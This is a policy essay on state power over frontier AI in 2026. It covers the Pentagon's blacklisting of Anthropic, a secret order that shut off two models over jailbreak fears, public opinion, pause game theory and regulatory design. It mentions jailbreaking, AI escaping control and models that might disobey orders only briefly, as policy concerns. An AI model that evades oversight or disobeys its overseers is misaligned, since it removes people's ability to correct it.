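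The two courts do disagree about free speech. The appeals court found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had tolerated its advocacy for years. Both courts relied on the continued negotiations. The appeals judges took them as a sign that the company's public statements had not provoked retaliation, while Lin inferred that officials did not believe they were dealing with a saboteur. The appeals court's account explains why the Pentagon stopped buying Claude, but it does much less to explain Trump's order to every other agency or Hegseth's attempt to cut Anthropic off from its private customers.

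Judge Karen Henderson wrote in dissent that Congress had been worried about things like sabotage by foreign adversaries, and that a contractor would now have to accept the secretary's demands or risk being labelled a threat, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. The National Law Review notes that under the majority's reading, even a software company that can cut off customers who don't pay could count as a supply chain risk, since it could deny the government access.

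Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on November 18, arguing that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) expected the government to appeal against Lin's ruling as well. In the meantime, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Other agencies may use Claude, and contractors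 may use it in the rest of their business.

### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, the government ordered the company to cut off access for every foreign national, including those living in the United States, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Online providers rarely know their users' nationality, so they would find it hard to obey such an order quickly in any other way.

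Officials worried about jailbreaking, which means bypassing the safeguards that stop a model from helping with illicit activities. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that other companies' models had them too. The government also feared that foreign military intelligence would obtain the models. If those fears were sound, the government did roughly what a safety agency should be able to do, and did it within days of the launch. Officials could also have had a good reason for secrecy, since publishing the details of a jailbreak helps people use it. But if every leading model had the same flaws, shutting down one company's models would not have made the public much safer.

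The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. The most likely basis is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company privately that it needs a licence for any activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. Commerce has often sent such letters to companies that sell chips and chipmaking equipment to China, restricting sales to specific buyers, but it had never sent one this broad. The order stops even a French student in Ohio from using Fable for her homework, which has little to do with weapons of mass destruction, although someone else might misuse the same model to build one.

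Nobody outside the government could tell why it had acted only against Anthropic, and some people suspected a connection with the Pentagon dispute. Commerce could have dispelled that suspicion by publishing its concerns and what a company had to fix. The government lifted the restrictions on June 30, after 18 days.

The order also broke sharply with the administration's own policy. In May 2025 Commerce had announced that it would scrap the previous administration's AI export rule, which it said would have stifled innovation. An executive order in early June 2026 credited the industry's growth to the removal of bureaucratic constraints, and the administration's order on testing AI models that month left participation voluntary. The government therefore could not use its testing scheme to stop a company, but it could do so overnight through a secret power. Just Security suggests that unless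 the government is willing to consider broader safety rules, Commerce may have no choice but to send one-off private directives.

The June order fell well short of the transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe models that Anthropic had asked for. Mittiga is willing to go further than most philosophers in allowing emergency powers, but the order also fell short of his test for them, because companies and the public could not see it and so could not check whether it was necessary or proportionate.

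### Would an AI safety law arm a despot?

Patel thinks the Pentagon dispute should alarm people who want to regulate AI, including Anthropic. He lists terms that safety advocates use, such as "catastrophic risk", "mass persuasion risk" and "autonomy risk", and argues that a government could define them however it liked. If a model tells users that the president's tariffs are a mistake, officials could call it manipulative and block it. If the model refuses to help with mass surveillance, they could call it a threat to national security. They could also forbid developers to give a model its own sense of right and wrong, on the grounds that a model that might disobey an order poses an autonomy risk.

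Patel supports this with the two threats Hegseth made in February, which relied on statutes that had nothing to do with AI. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950 to keep steel mills and ammunition factories running during the Korean War, and Patel describes the supply chain power as a way to keep components from the Chinese company Huawei out of American military hardware. He argues that if officials can turn these laws against an AI company, they would do much worse with a law written for AI.

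Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, replies that one can support oversight of AI and oppose its abuse. He is right, and his point answers the charge that Anthropic is hypocritical for wanting regulation and then objecting to the Pentagon. But Patel is predicting what officials will do with the powers they get, and he could be right even if the people who asked for those powers meant well.

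A better reply is that the abuse, if Lin was right to call it one, happened without any AI safety law. The lack of one did not protect Anthropic, because a determined government already had many other powers it could use. Patel himself lists several more ways to put pressure on a company, including antitrust cases and permits for the power plants that data centres need. What matters, therefore, is how much a new law would add to these powers. A licensing agency that could block any model would add a lot, while a duty to report serious incidents would add very little.

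The two court rulings also provide a rough test of Patel's claim about vague terms, because both cases involved the same company, department and conduct. Anthropic won under the statute that covers an adversary who might "subvert" a system, and lost under the one that covers any person who might "manipulate" it. The test is imperfect because different judges heard the cases and also disagreed about the speech claim, but the appeals court itself distinguished the two statutes by their wording. The rulings support Patel's fear of broad terms, but they also suggest that narrow ones can protect a company, so how legislators draft a safety law matters a great deal.

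The ruling of September 25 may also be bad for safety. Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines, a former director of national intelligence, urged the full court to reconsider it. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they warned that no company could keep a promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked might get it blacklisted. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests is one of the main ways developers prevent misuse, but on the majority's reading, it can also make a developer a supply chain risk. One part of a government could then punish companies for safeguards that another part required.

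### Can a state leave this technology in private hands?

Ben Thompson, a technology writer, thinks such a clash was predictable. Amodei and others have compared AI to nuclear weapons. Thompson wrote, in a passage Patel quotes, that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the military, "the U.S. would absolutely be incentivized to destroy that company". Leopold Aschenbrenner, a writer on AI and a friend of Patel's, argued in 2024 that it would be insane for the government to let a start-up develop superintelligence.

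Patel replies that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI is more like industrialisation, which changed every part of the economy. Industrialisation also made terrible weapons possible, and free societies banned or regulated those weapons without giving the state power over every factory. Patel also argues that the government could have signed a contract with any of Anthropic's half a dozen competitors instead. OpenAI's deal on the day of the announcement supports this point.

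The second reply works only while there are competitors, as Patel accepts. He agrees that if only one organisation could build robot armies and superhuman hackers, and might take over the world with them, it should not be a private company. He and Thompson therefore disagree mainly about how many companies will stay near the frontier. If AI speeds up its own development and one company pulls far ahead, Patel's argument would support state control, although he doubts that the Pentagon or the White House would be any better qualified to be in charge.

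Thompson's argument is about what states will do, not whether they would be right to do it. If he is correct, however, it may be that no government will allow the combination of powerful AI and a weak state that opponents of a strong regime are arguing for. It would then matter even more whether the state took control through a statute with limits or through a post on social media.

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that elected leaders must decide how the military uses AI. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, made the same argument when the appeals court first sided with the government in April. MeriTalk quotes him as saying that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company". This is the government's best argument, because voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. A company that can veto military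 decisions has power that no one gave it, which should also concern people who worry about the concentration of power.

But Anthropic's veto was weaker than this suggests. The company could refuse to sell and could complain, but it had no technical means of stopping the Pentagon from using a model the Pentagon already had. Patel also rejects the idea that citizens have a duty to help an elected leader who wants to spy on them. Congress is elected too, and it had written a narrow definition of a supply chain risk that Hegseth, in Lin's judgement, ignored, so an argument from democracy supports obeying the law at least as much as deferring to the president.

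### Phone records and nuclear weapons

The Pentagon maintained that mass surveillance was already illegal, so Anthropic did not need its own rule against it. Patel thinks anyone who remembers the Patriot Act would be naive to accept this. The act, passed after the attacks of September 11, 2001, let the government demand records that were "relevant" to an investigation. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, used it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Officials argued that all the records were relevant because some might be useful later. A secret court had approved the programme for years when Edward Snowden, a former contractor, revealed it in 2013.

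Congress eventually corrected this abuse by ending the bulk collection in 2015, but only because somebody had broken the law to reveal what the government was doing. The programme had a judge, a statute and a stated purpose, the safeguards people usually propose for an AI regime. They failed partly because the court heard only the government's side and the public could not read the court's reasoning. The June order was also secret, though Anthropic at least knew about it and could announce it.

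Governments have restricted nuclear technology while exempting their own weapons programmes. The United States made nuclear material a government monopoly in 1946 and did not let private companies own reactors until 1954. Meanwhile it kept making bombs, and by the late 1960s it had more than 30,000 warheads. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons accepted inspections of their civilian plants, while the five recognised nuclear powers kept their arsenals. The five promised to negotiate about disarmament, but none has disarmed.

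The American government's position in 2026 followed the same pattern. In February it wanted a model with fewer limits for its own use, and in June it wanted the public to have less access to models whose limits were weak. This has an innocent explanation, since two departments were dealing with different problems and armies are allowed many things that civilians are not. But a military exemption makes little sense if the danger is unaligned AI. A uranium bomb is safer in a guarded bunker than in a shop, but an AI system that its makers can't control is dangerous no matter who owns it. A regime that halted every company but left military laboratories alone could increase the risk of tyranny without removing the risk from AI.

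However, even an unfair and self-serving regime can reduce the danger it was set up to address. The nuclear treaty's inspections probably helped keep the number of nuclear states small, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945.

### How much can these cases prove?

Two disputes in one year, between one administration and one company, can't show how often governments abuse power over AI. Court disputes are also an unusual sample, because a regulator that quietly does its job rarely makes the news. Some abuse may also go unseen, since a company that gives in to a private threat has reason to keep quiet about it. In a January 9 memo, Hegseth told the Pentagon to put the "any lawful use" term into every AI contract, and the dispute with Anthropic became public mainly because the company refused.

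Even a few cases can refute a sweeping claim. If Lin read the record correctly, the blacklisting is strong evidence against the assumption, made by some supporters of a strong regime, that governments will use their powers only against the danger that justified them. The June order refutes the assumption, sometimes made by sceptics, that governments are too slow or too weak to restrain a leading AI company. Within three days of the launch, officials got two of the most capable models in the world turned off, without a dedicated AI agency or, as far as anyone knows, a new law.

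Howard and Lerman (2026) report in *DeepSeek Order Raises Stakes For AI Supply Chain Diligence* that by early December the government had also used supply chain powers to restrict the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek is much closer to the foreign threat that Congress had in mind. The same kind of power can therefore be used as intended in one case and, arguably, to retaliate in another, and the Anthropic cases alone don't show which use is more common.

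None of this is evidence of a lasting tyranny. Lin blocked the blacklisting within a month, and the government lifted the June order itself. In the formula for expected loss, such harm counts toward C, the ordinary cost of a regime, and not q, the probability of a tyranny that nobody can remove. To argue for a higher q, critics have to show that the courts, the press and rival companies would stop working as checks. The cases offer a little evidence for this. When the appeals court refused to suspend the designation in April, it weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a war. Courts often defer in this way, and a government that says it is preventing human extinction would ask for even more deference.

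The checks may also have worked as well as they did because the company that needed them was rich. Anthropic told the court that the blacklisting could cost it several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, but its reported value still rose above $900 billion, and it could afford to fight in two courts at once. More than a hundred of its business customers had contacted it in alarm. A start-up that lost that many might not have survived long enough to get a ruling. Varona (2026), in *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, reports the company's warning that American firms now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. If the full appeals court lets the September decision stand, smaller developers that sell to the military will have to decide whether they can risk setting any red lines.

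## Could a strong regime be adopted and kept?

The order of June 12 bound one American company for 18 days. To prevent an AI catastrophe, a regime would have to bind every frontier developer, including those in China, for years. A government would have to adopt it, rivals would have to join or be too weak to refuse, and later leaders would have to keep it. These are separate problems. Most Americans already want stricter rules, for example, but their support does not bring China in.

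### What American voters want

A poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, published in October 2026, found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow" (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly less than half said the same about competing with China.

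Wanting AI to slow down is different from wanting it to stop. YouGov interviewed 2,051 adults for CBS News between September 16 and 18, with a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few thought AI should stop completely, and most thought the United States had to develop it faster than China. The United States can slow down and still develop AI faster than China only if China slows down too.

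The polls that asked most directly about a ban are older. In September 2023, YouGov surveyed 1,118 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 63% said regulation should aim to actively prevent superintelligence, according to Vox's *AI that's smarter than humans?*. The institute polled another 1,228 people in January 2025, and 73% wanted mandatory safety measures and approval by a government board before deployment. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* reports that when the only options were a ban on more powerful AI and no regulation, 48% chose the ban and 18% no regulation. Because that question offered nothing in between, it is better evidence that few people want no rules than that many support a moratorium.

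The public worries more about AI taking jobs than about extinction. In an autumn 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs and 33% saw a high risk that it would lead to human extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. About two thirds opposed new data centres. On November 3, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and sided against the industry in nearly all of them, by a CNBC count that Political Wire reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure*. The votes show that local campaigns can beat a rich industry, though a company that loses in one town can build in another. They are weak evidence of support for controls on training, because opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

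Well before the incidents of 2026, most people wanted new models to require government approval, so public opinion is probably not the main reason the United States has no licensing law.

### Why Congress has not acted

By the start of December 2026, no federal law required a licence to train or release a frontier model. The White House's testing scheme is voluntary, and the national framework it published in March is four pages long and imposes no obligations (National Law Review, *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time*). In December 2025, Donald Trump also told federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding grants from the states that passed them. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) describes opposition from governors and from lawmakers in both parties.

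Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills to regulate the AI industry or help it grow. In June the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a framework that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Kelley (2026), in *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*. By November Trahan was rewriting the pair's FRONTIER Act, perhaps without Obernolte. Her version would override only weaker state laws, and it would make companies report more safety incidents and accept audits when AI helps build its own successors, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The requirements on companies are mostly duties to disclose, the lowest of the six levels of state involvement. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to go much further and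 has called for a forced pause and a ban on the most advanced AI.

The midterm elections improved the prospects for some kind of law. From January, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, and more than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding him takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes. Democrats would therefore need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The Pulse of NH reports that he has called warnings about AI a "hoax" and says that tech leaders have signed a "constitution" to police themselves. Unless he changes his mind, Congress is unlikely to enact a licensing law before his term ends in January 2029. His administration could still stop a particular model without a new law, as the Commerce Department did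 in June.

Both parties have an economic reason to hesitate. The United States grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, and Axios attributed part of the upward revision to that figure to investment in AI (*U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). Anthropic was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading in November, according to the Associated Press. When Nvidia's chief executive resigned that month, the chipmaker lost about $1 trillion in market value within days, although nobody had restricted its domestic sales. (The board reinstated him 11 days later.) A moratorium could do far more damage, and legislators would have to justify that damage without being able to point to the disaster they had prevented. Licensing would cost much less, since companies could keep selling approved models.

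Company leaders are no longer united against limits. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that on September 12, leaders of three rival laboratories endorsed Dario Amodei's call for a slower pace within nine hours. *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* (The Business Times) reports that Amodei used "pacing" to mean taking enough time to make models safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it. He didn't ask anyone to stop training.

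David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dared the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeal was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies already on top. His suspicion is reasonable, but competitors who agree to slow development may be breaking antitrust law, and The Business Times notes that nobody knows whether enforcers would allow it. Congress could pass a law permitting such agreements.

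### Why rivals might wait for each other

Amodei accepts that if US companies slow by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects will pull ahead. Many people conclude that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, whatever the other does. Carlsmith thinks they may instead be in a stag hunt. In that game, two hunters can catch a stag if both stay at their posts, but either can leave to catch a hare alone, so each hunter's choice depends on whether they trust the other to stay.

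In his example, your country and a rival could each build superintelligence. If you build it first, there is a 50% chance of extinction, and otherwise you lead the world. If your rival builds it first, the chance of extinction is 60%, and otherwise the rival leads. If neither rushes, the chance is 10%, and otherwise the result is somewhere between a world you lead and one your rival leads.

Carlsmith gives only the risks, so the values here are illustrative: extinction is worth 0 to you, a world you lead 1, a world your rival leads 0.4, and a shared world 0.7, halfway between the two. The table gives your expected value, assuming each side has an even chance of finishing first if both rush.

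| | Your rival waits | Your rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| You wait | 0.90 × 0.7 = 0.63 | 0.40 × 0.4 = 0.16 |
| You rush | 0.50 × 1 = 0.50 | (0.50 × 1 + 0.40 × 0.4) ÷ 2 = 0.33 |

If your rival rushes, rushing is worth 0.33 to you and waiting 0.16, because you might win and you think your own AI is a little safer. If your rival waits, waiting is worth 0.63 and rushing 0.50. Rushing would then give you a better position if humanity survived, but it would raise the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%. The outcomes where both sides rush and where both wait are therefore stable, since neither side gains by changing course alone. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which rushing would be better whatever your rival did.

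With these values, waiting is the better choice if you think there is more than about a 57% chance that your rival is waiting too. Inspectors could therefore make a difference without catching every hidden data centre, provided they made cheating seem unlikely enough. But Carlsmith warns that a government that announces its rival is bound to cheat may make this come true, because it gives the rival a reason to rush.

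He cautions that real leaders may not be in a stag hunt, because they may hold false beliefs about the risks or values that make racing attractive. The stag hunt breaks down easily when even one of its assumptions is changed.

| What a leader believes | If the rival waits: wait / rush | If the rival rushes: wait / rush |
|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's risks | **0.63** / 0.50 | 0.16 / **0.33** |
| AI carries no risk of extinction | 0.70 / **1.00** | 0.40 / **0.70** |
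| Our own AI carries a 30% risk, not 50% | 0.63 / **0.70** | 0.16 / **0.43** |
| Even if both wait, the risk is still 40% | 0.42 / **0.50** | 0.16 / **0.33** |
| A world the rival leads is as bad as extinction | 0.45 / **0.50** | 0 / **0.25** |

Any one of these beliefs is enough to make a leader rush, whatever the rival does. Overconfidence is a danger because both sides may think their own AI is safer, and at least one of them must be wrong. A leader who despairs of safety research will also rush, because waiting looks pointless. A leader who sees domination by the rival as no better than extinction will rush too, which means the fear of tyranny can drive the race.

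In the last three rows, the leader still prefers both sides waiting to both sides rushing. That is a prisoner's dilemma, and an agreement with real enforcement could solve it. A leader who sees no risk has nothing to gain from an agreement, since both outcomes are worth 0.70 and a halt also delays the benefits of AI. Trump's remarks suggest that he is closest to this kind of leader. Evidence of the danger might persuade him to accept an agreement, but better verification would not.

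Some assumptions make cooperation easier. Carlsmith points out that if two rushed AI projects are more dangerous than one, because each could fail in its own way, a country might do better to wait even while its rival rushes.

### Who would approve the next model?

If both governments want to wait until the next step is safe, somebody has to decide when it is. Within one country, a company can give a regulator its safety case, including any secrets, because the regulator doesn't build AI and has no use for them. Carlsmith compares such a regulator to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies planes but doesn't make them.

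No such neutral party exists between rivals. If an American company sent its safety case to an international agency with Chinese staff, US officials would assume that its algorithms had reached Beijing. Chinese officials would likewise assume that a Chinese company's algorithms had reached Washington if the agency had American staff. A leak from the agency would also make the pause harder to maintain, because a hidden project that obtained the latest methods could do more with whatever chips it had.

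The governments could share their methods openly, but the leader would lose its advantage, even if the agreement later collapsed. Carlsmith expects national security officials to find that very hard to accept. One coalition could instead approve its own models and forbid everyone else's. This would protect its secrets, but it would also create the concentration of power that he fears most. He raises the possibility that AI tools could one day check a safety case without revealing it to a rival's officials.

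The remaining option is to approve nothing, as in MIRI's draft treaty. This may be the easiest agreement for rivals to verify, because inspectors only have to confirm that nobody is training a large model and don't need to see anyone's algorithms. Carlsmith thinks such a plan is less likely to win support because it offers no way forward. It also makes the approval problem worse in the end, and may be the hardest agreement to leave, because governments would still have to settle the postponed question of who can lift the halt.

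### What companies and governments have tried

On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way that others could verify. The pause would have to cover well-resourced developers in several countries. Anthropic thought that one developer pausing alone would accomplish much less, because it would only change who was in front.

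Anthropic's offer is like that of a hunter who will stay if the others do, but it leaves open what would trigger the pause, what would end it and who would decide. In *Anthropic's call for AI development pause deserves attention. It also raises questions*, Jungpil Hahn of the National University of Singapore asks what the pause is supposed to lead to. He argues that it would merely put off the problem unless somebody defines how much progress in alignment would be enough. He adds that nuclear arms control restricted weapons without pausing physics research, and that it relied on inspections and a balance of power that gave each side a reason to comply.

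Three days before it published the proposal, Anthropic filed confidentially to go public. Five days after publishing it, the company released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) treats the releases as evidence that leading firms won't slow down voluntarily. The releases didn't break Anthropic's promise, because nobody had met its conditions. But the promise doesn't require Anthropic to give up anything until somebody does, so it is only weak evidence of what the company would do.

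The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that has long studied rules for the internet, thinks a pause is unworkable. It argues that every government and company would have to comply, but each would have a strong incentive to cheat. Nobody could enforce the pause against a large country that refused, even after detecting a violation. A working pause would also require surveillance and control of computing worldwide. The group once promoted a neutral international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks. It learned that the hard part is getting rival states to commit, and it expects Anthropic's planned research on verification to face the same obstacle.

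The point about commitment is persuasive, but the claim that countries have a strong incentive to cheat assumes that winning the race is mostly a prize, which Carlsmith disputes. Leaders who think they have a 50% chance of killing their own citizens have a strong incentive not to cheat. The Internet Governance Project doubts that self-improving AI would escape control, so it sees more reason for countries to cheat. It could still be right about what governments will do, since many leaders share its doubts. But some workable pauses would need less surveillance than it describes, because for a few years inspectors could concentrate on chip factories and large data centres.

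China's government set out its general position in October 2023, in its *Global AI Governance Initiative*. It wants AI to remain under human control and supports talks at the United Nations on an international body to govern AI, but opposes exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. This position leaves room for a treaty between equals, but very little for Amodei's earlier plan of a democratic coalition that would pressure China to join. The initiative contains no promise to limit training. In September 2026, Berkowitz saw no sign in China of second thoughts like those of American executives.

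Analysts at Fudan University, who do not speak for the Chinese government, agree that a pause would need both the United States and China. They doubt one is possible, because companies can hide training runs and thousands of smaller developers would fall outside any agreement. They also point to the deals that let eight American technology firms put AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, where outsiders can't inspect it. Such deals may make an American proposal to pause seem less sincere in China than it does in the United States.

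Pressure has not reliably worked on China either. Muhammad Amir, in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn't*, notes that within a year after the United States tightened export controls, the Chinese firm SMIC was making the kind of advanced phone chip they were meant to block. He would give up on a pause and seek limits that benefit each side whatever the other does, such as a rule that a human must authorise lethal force. Such limits would make accidental war less likely, but they would not slow the development of unaligned AI.

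Diplomats have made two further attempts. In one, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States and China, the two governments whose restraint matters most, did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta.

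Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. A year is very little time to agree on a treaty, but AI can change a great deal in that time. Epoch AI's best guess is that by that deadline, matching today's best models will take a tenth of the compute it takes now.

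### Would it last?

Treaties between enemies have sometimes held for a long time. MIRI's Peter Barnett cites the START agreements, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep mistrust. Anthropic cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which the two countries signed in 1987. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of cheating. An AI pause a third as long would be enough for most of what Carlsmith hopes to achieve. He also mentions the convention that banned biological weapons without an effective means of verification. The Soviet Union ran a huge secret weapons programme despite the ban.

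These cases suggest that inspections matter more than trust, though there are too few treaties to prove it. A pause on AI would probably be harder to keep than these treaties were. Agreeing not to build missiles doesn't make them cheaper to build, but the cost of training a given model keeps falling. Cheating on a pause would therefore keep getting cheaper, and each new government would be more tempted to do it than the one before.

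American chip policy shows how quickly a government can change its policy, even under the same president. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia, the Trump administration agreed to let it sell H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May, officials had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, although none had shipped. In November 2026, the administration tightened the rules on Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad, and leaders of both parties in the House backed further limits, as Lau and colleagues recount.

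A law is harder to reverse than an administrative decision, and a treaty gives other countries a reason to object when a member leaves. But neither helps much if voters decide, after several years without a serious incident, that the danger was imaginary.

### Is the window closing?

Barnett thinks governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use it. He lists 15 developments that could cause this and judges how easily anyone could undo each one.

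| Kind of development | Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as scattered chips, cheaper training and copied models | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Political, such as company lobbying and refusal of inspections | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The political obstacles include companies that grow rich enough to block regulation and a society that depends too heavily on AI to risk restraining it. The United States and China could each bring their allies into an agreement now, but this will be harder if more countries develop frontier AI or stop following either power. A war between the United States and China would end even basic talks.

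Barnett warns that nobody can tell when a technical obstacle has become permanent. Officials don't know how many scattered chips are too many, or which model will be the first capable of building a dangerous successor. He therefore wants them to act before the evidence is clear. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

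Carlsmith is more hopeful that politics will speed up. He expects AI's effects to become harder to deny as more people feel them. He also borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. In the Second World War, the Allies mobilised 60 to 80 million people and spent about $6 trillion in today's money. If leaders came to see AI as a comparable threat, they could do things that look absurd now.

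Opinions moved quickly in 2026. In 2023 Amodei had seen little sense in slowing down, but by September 2026 he considered the situation "totally different", according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*. The Hugging Face break-in was one reason. On September 9 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and warned that companies might be building systems they couldn't control. Within days, members of Congress were begging the Speaker to keep the House in session so they could act on AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found them more willing to regulate but cautioned that regulation might not come quickly. By December they had founded a cross-party AI safety caucus with more than two dozen members but had not passed a safety law.

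A visible disaster would put much more pressure on governments than a resignation would, but Barnett's table shows the risk of relying on a disaster. Political will can recover in weeks, but no number of inspectors can recall a dangerous model that thousands of people have copied. Waiting works only if the first disaster is bad enough to frighten governments but mild enough that they can still control AI. If the public blamed a rival country for the disaster, the two governments might race faster instead of regulating.

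Fear also affects which rules governments adopt. In late October, The New York Times reported that US intelligence officials believed a Chinese intelligence asset had a close relationship with Nvidia's chief executive. Within a month, the Commerce Department had closed a loophole and blacklisted seven companies. Because the scandal was about China, the new rules limit what Chinese developers can obtain but do nothing about a model that escapes from an American laboratory. The June order had a similar gap. It did not restrict development, because officials were worried about who could use Anthropic's models.

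After a catastrophe, legislators would have days to decide questions that specialists have not settled in years, such as how much compute to allow and who may lift a ban. They would probably grant broad powers, since nobody wants to be blamed for a second disaster. A badly designed ban could then provoke a backlash, and Carlsmith worries about efforts that polarise people without making anyone safer. Pandemic lockdowns are a warning, because although officials learned a good deal from them, many voters became less willing to accept another.

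In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Their statement, described in Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, doesn't ask anyone to pause now. Barnett's proposals fit this approach. Governments could start to track chips, make companies report dangerous capabilities, and exchange the locations of major data centres with their rivals. The first two don't need China's consent, and together they would cost far less than a moratorium. Legislators could also decide in advance what would trigger a halt and how it would end. This would give a frightened government a plan to follow, but a government that wanted to abuse the plan could use it just as easily.

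## Can state power over AI be limited by design?

When legislators set rules in advance for halting an AI model, they can also limit how officials use the power to order a halt. The aim is to let a government stop a dangerous model quickly without letting it punish a company it dislikes or take the model for itself. Several designs could help, but most prevent one kind of abuse and not another.

### Amodei's plan and two alternatives

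Until 2026 Dario Amodei mostly backed laws that made developers disclose their tests and incidents, because he thought nobody knew enough to write good binding rules. In his June essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argues that the risks are now clear enough to regulate AI roughly as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates aircraft. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release only if it posed an unacceptable risk of one of these four kinds. The essay also proposes limits on what the state may do with AI.

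Amodei runs a company that these rules would bind, and rules can protect firms already rich enough to comply. Rozen (2026), in *Anthropic urges US not to block state AI laws*, reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it took its proposals to Congress. Amodei's proposed limits on the state also cover surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects of Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

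The proposed exemptions count against the suspicion that he wants to keep competitors out. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), which accompanied the essay, would exempt any developer that trains with less than 10²⁵ FLOP, and any that neither earns $500 million a year from AI nor spends $1 billion a year on research. Most start-ups would therefore be exempt. The company is more tentative than its chief executive about blocking models. It offers legislators a range of options and suggests that they could start with a lighter one.

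OpenAI had published its own plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that the plan's outside evaluator could not block a release, and that most of what the plan needs to work does not exist yet.

In *The most important question nobody's asking about AI*, Dwarkesh Patel proposes regulating AI without an approval agency. He would ban specific destructive uses, such as cyberattacks, that would also be illegal without AI. Other laws would bar the government from using AI for mass surveillance and censorship. This approach would give officials much less power to abuse. But a ban on uses works by deterring users, so it would do little to stop an AI system from causing harm that nobody asked for.

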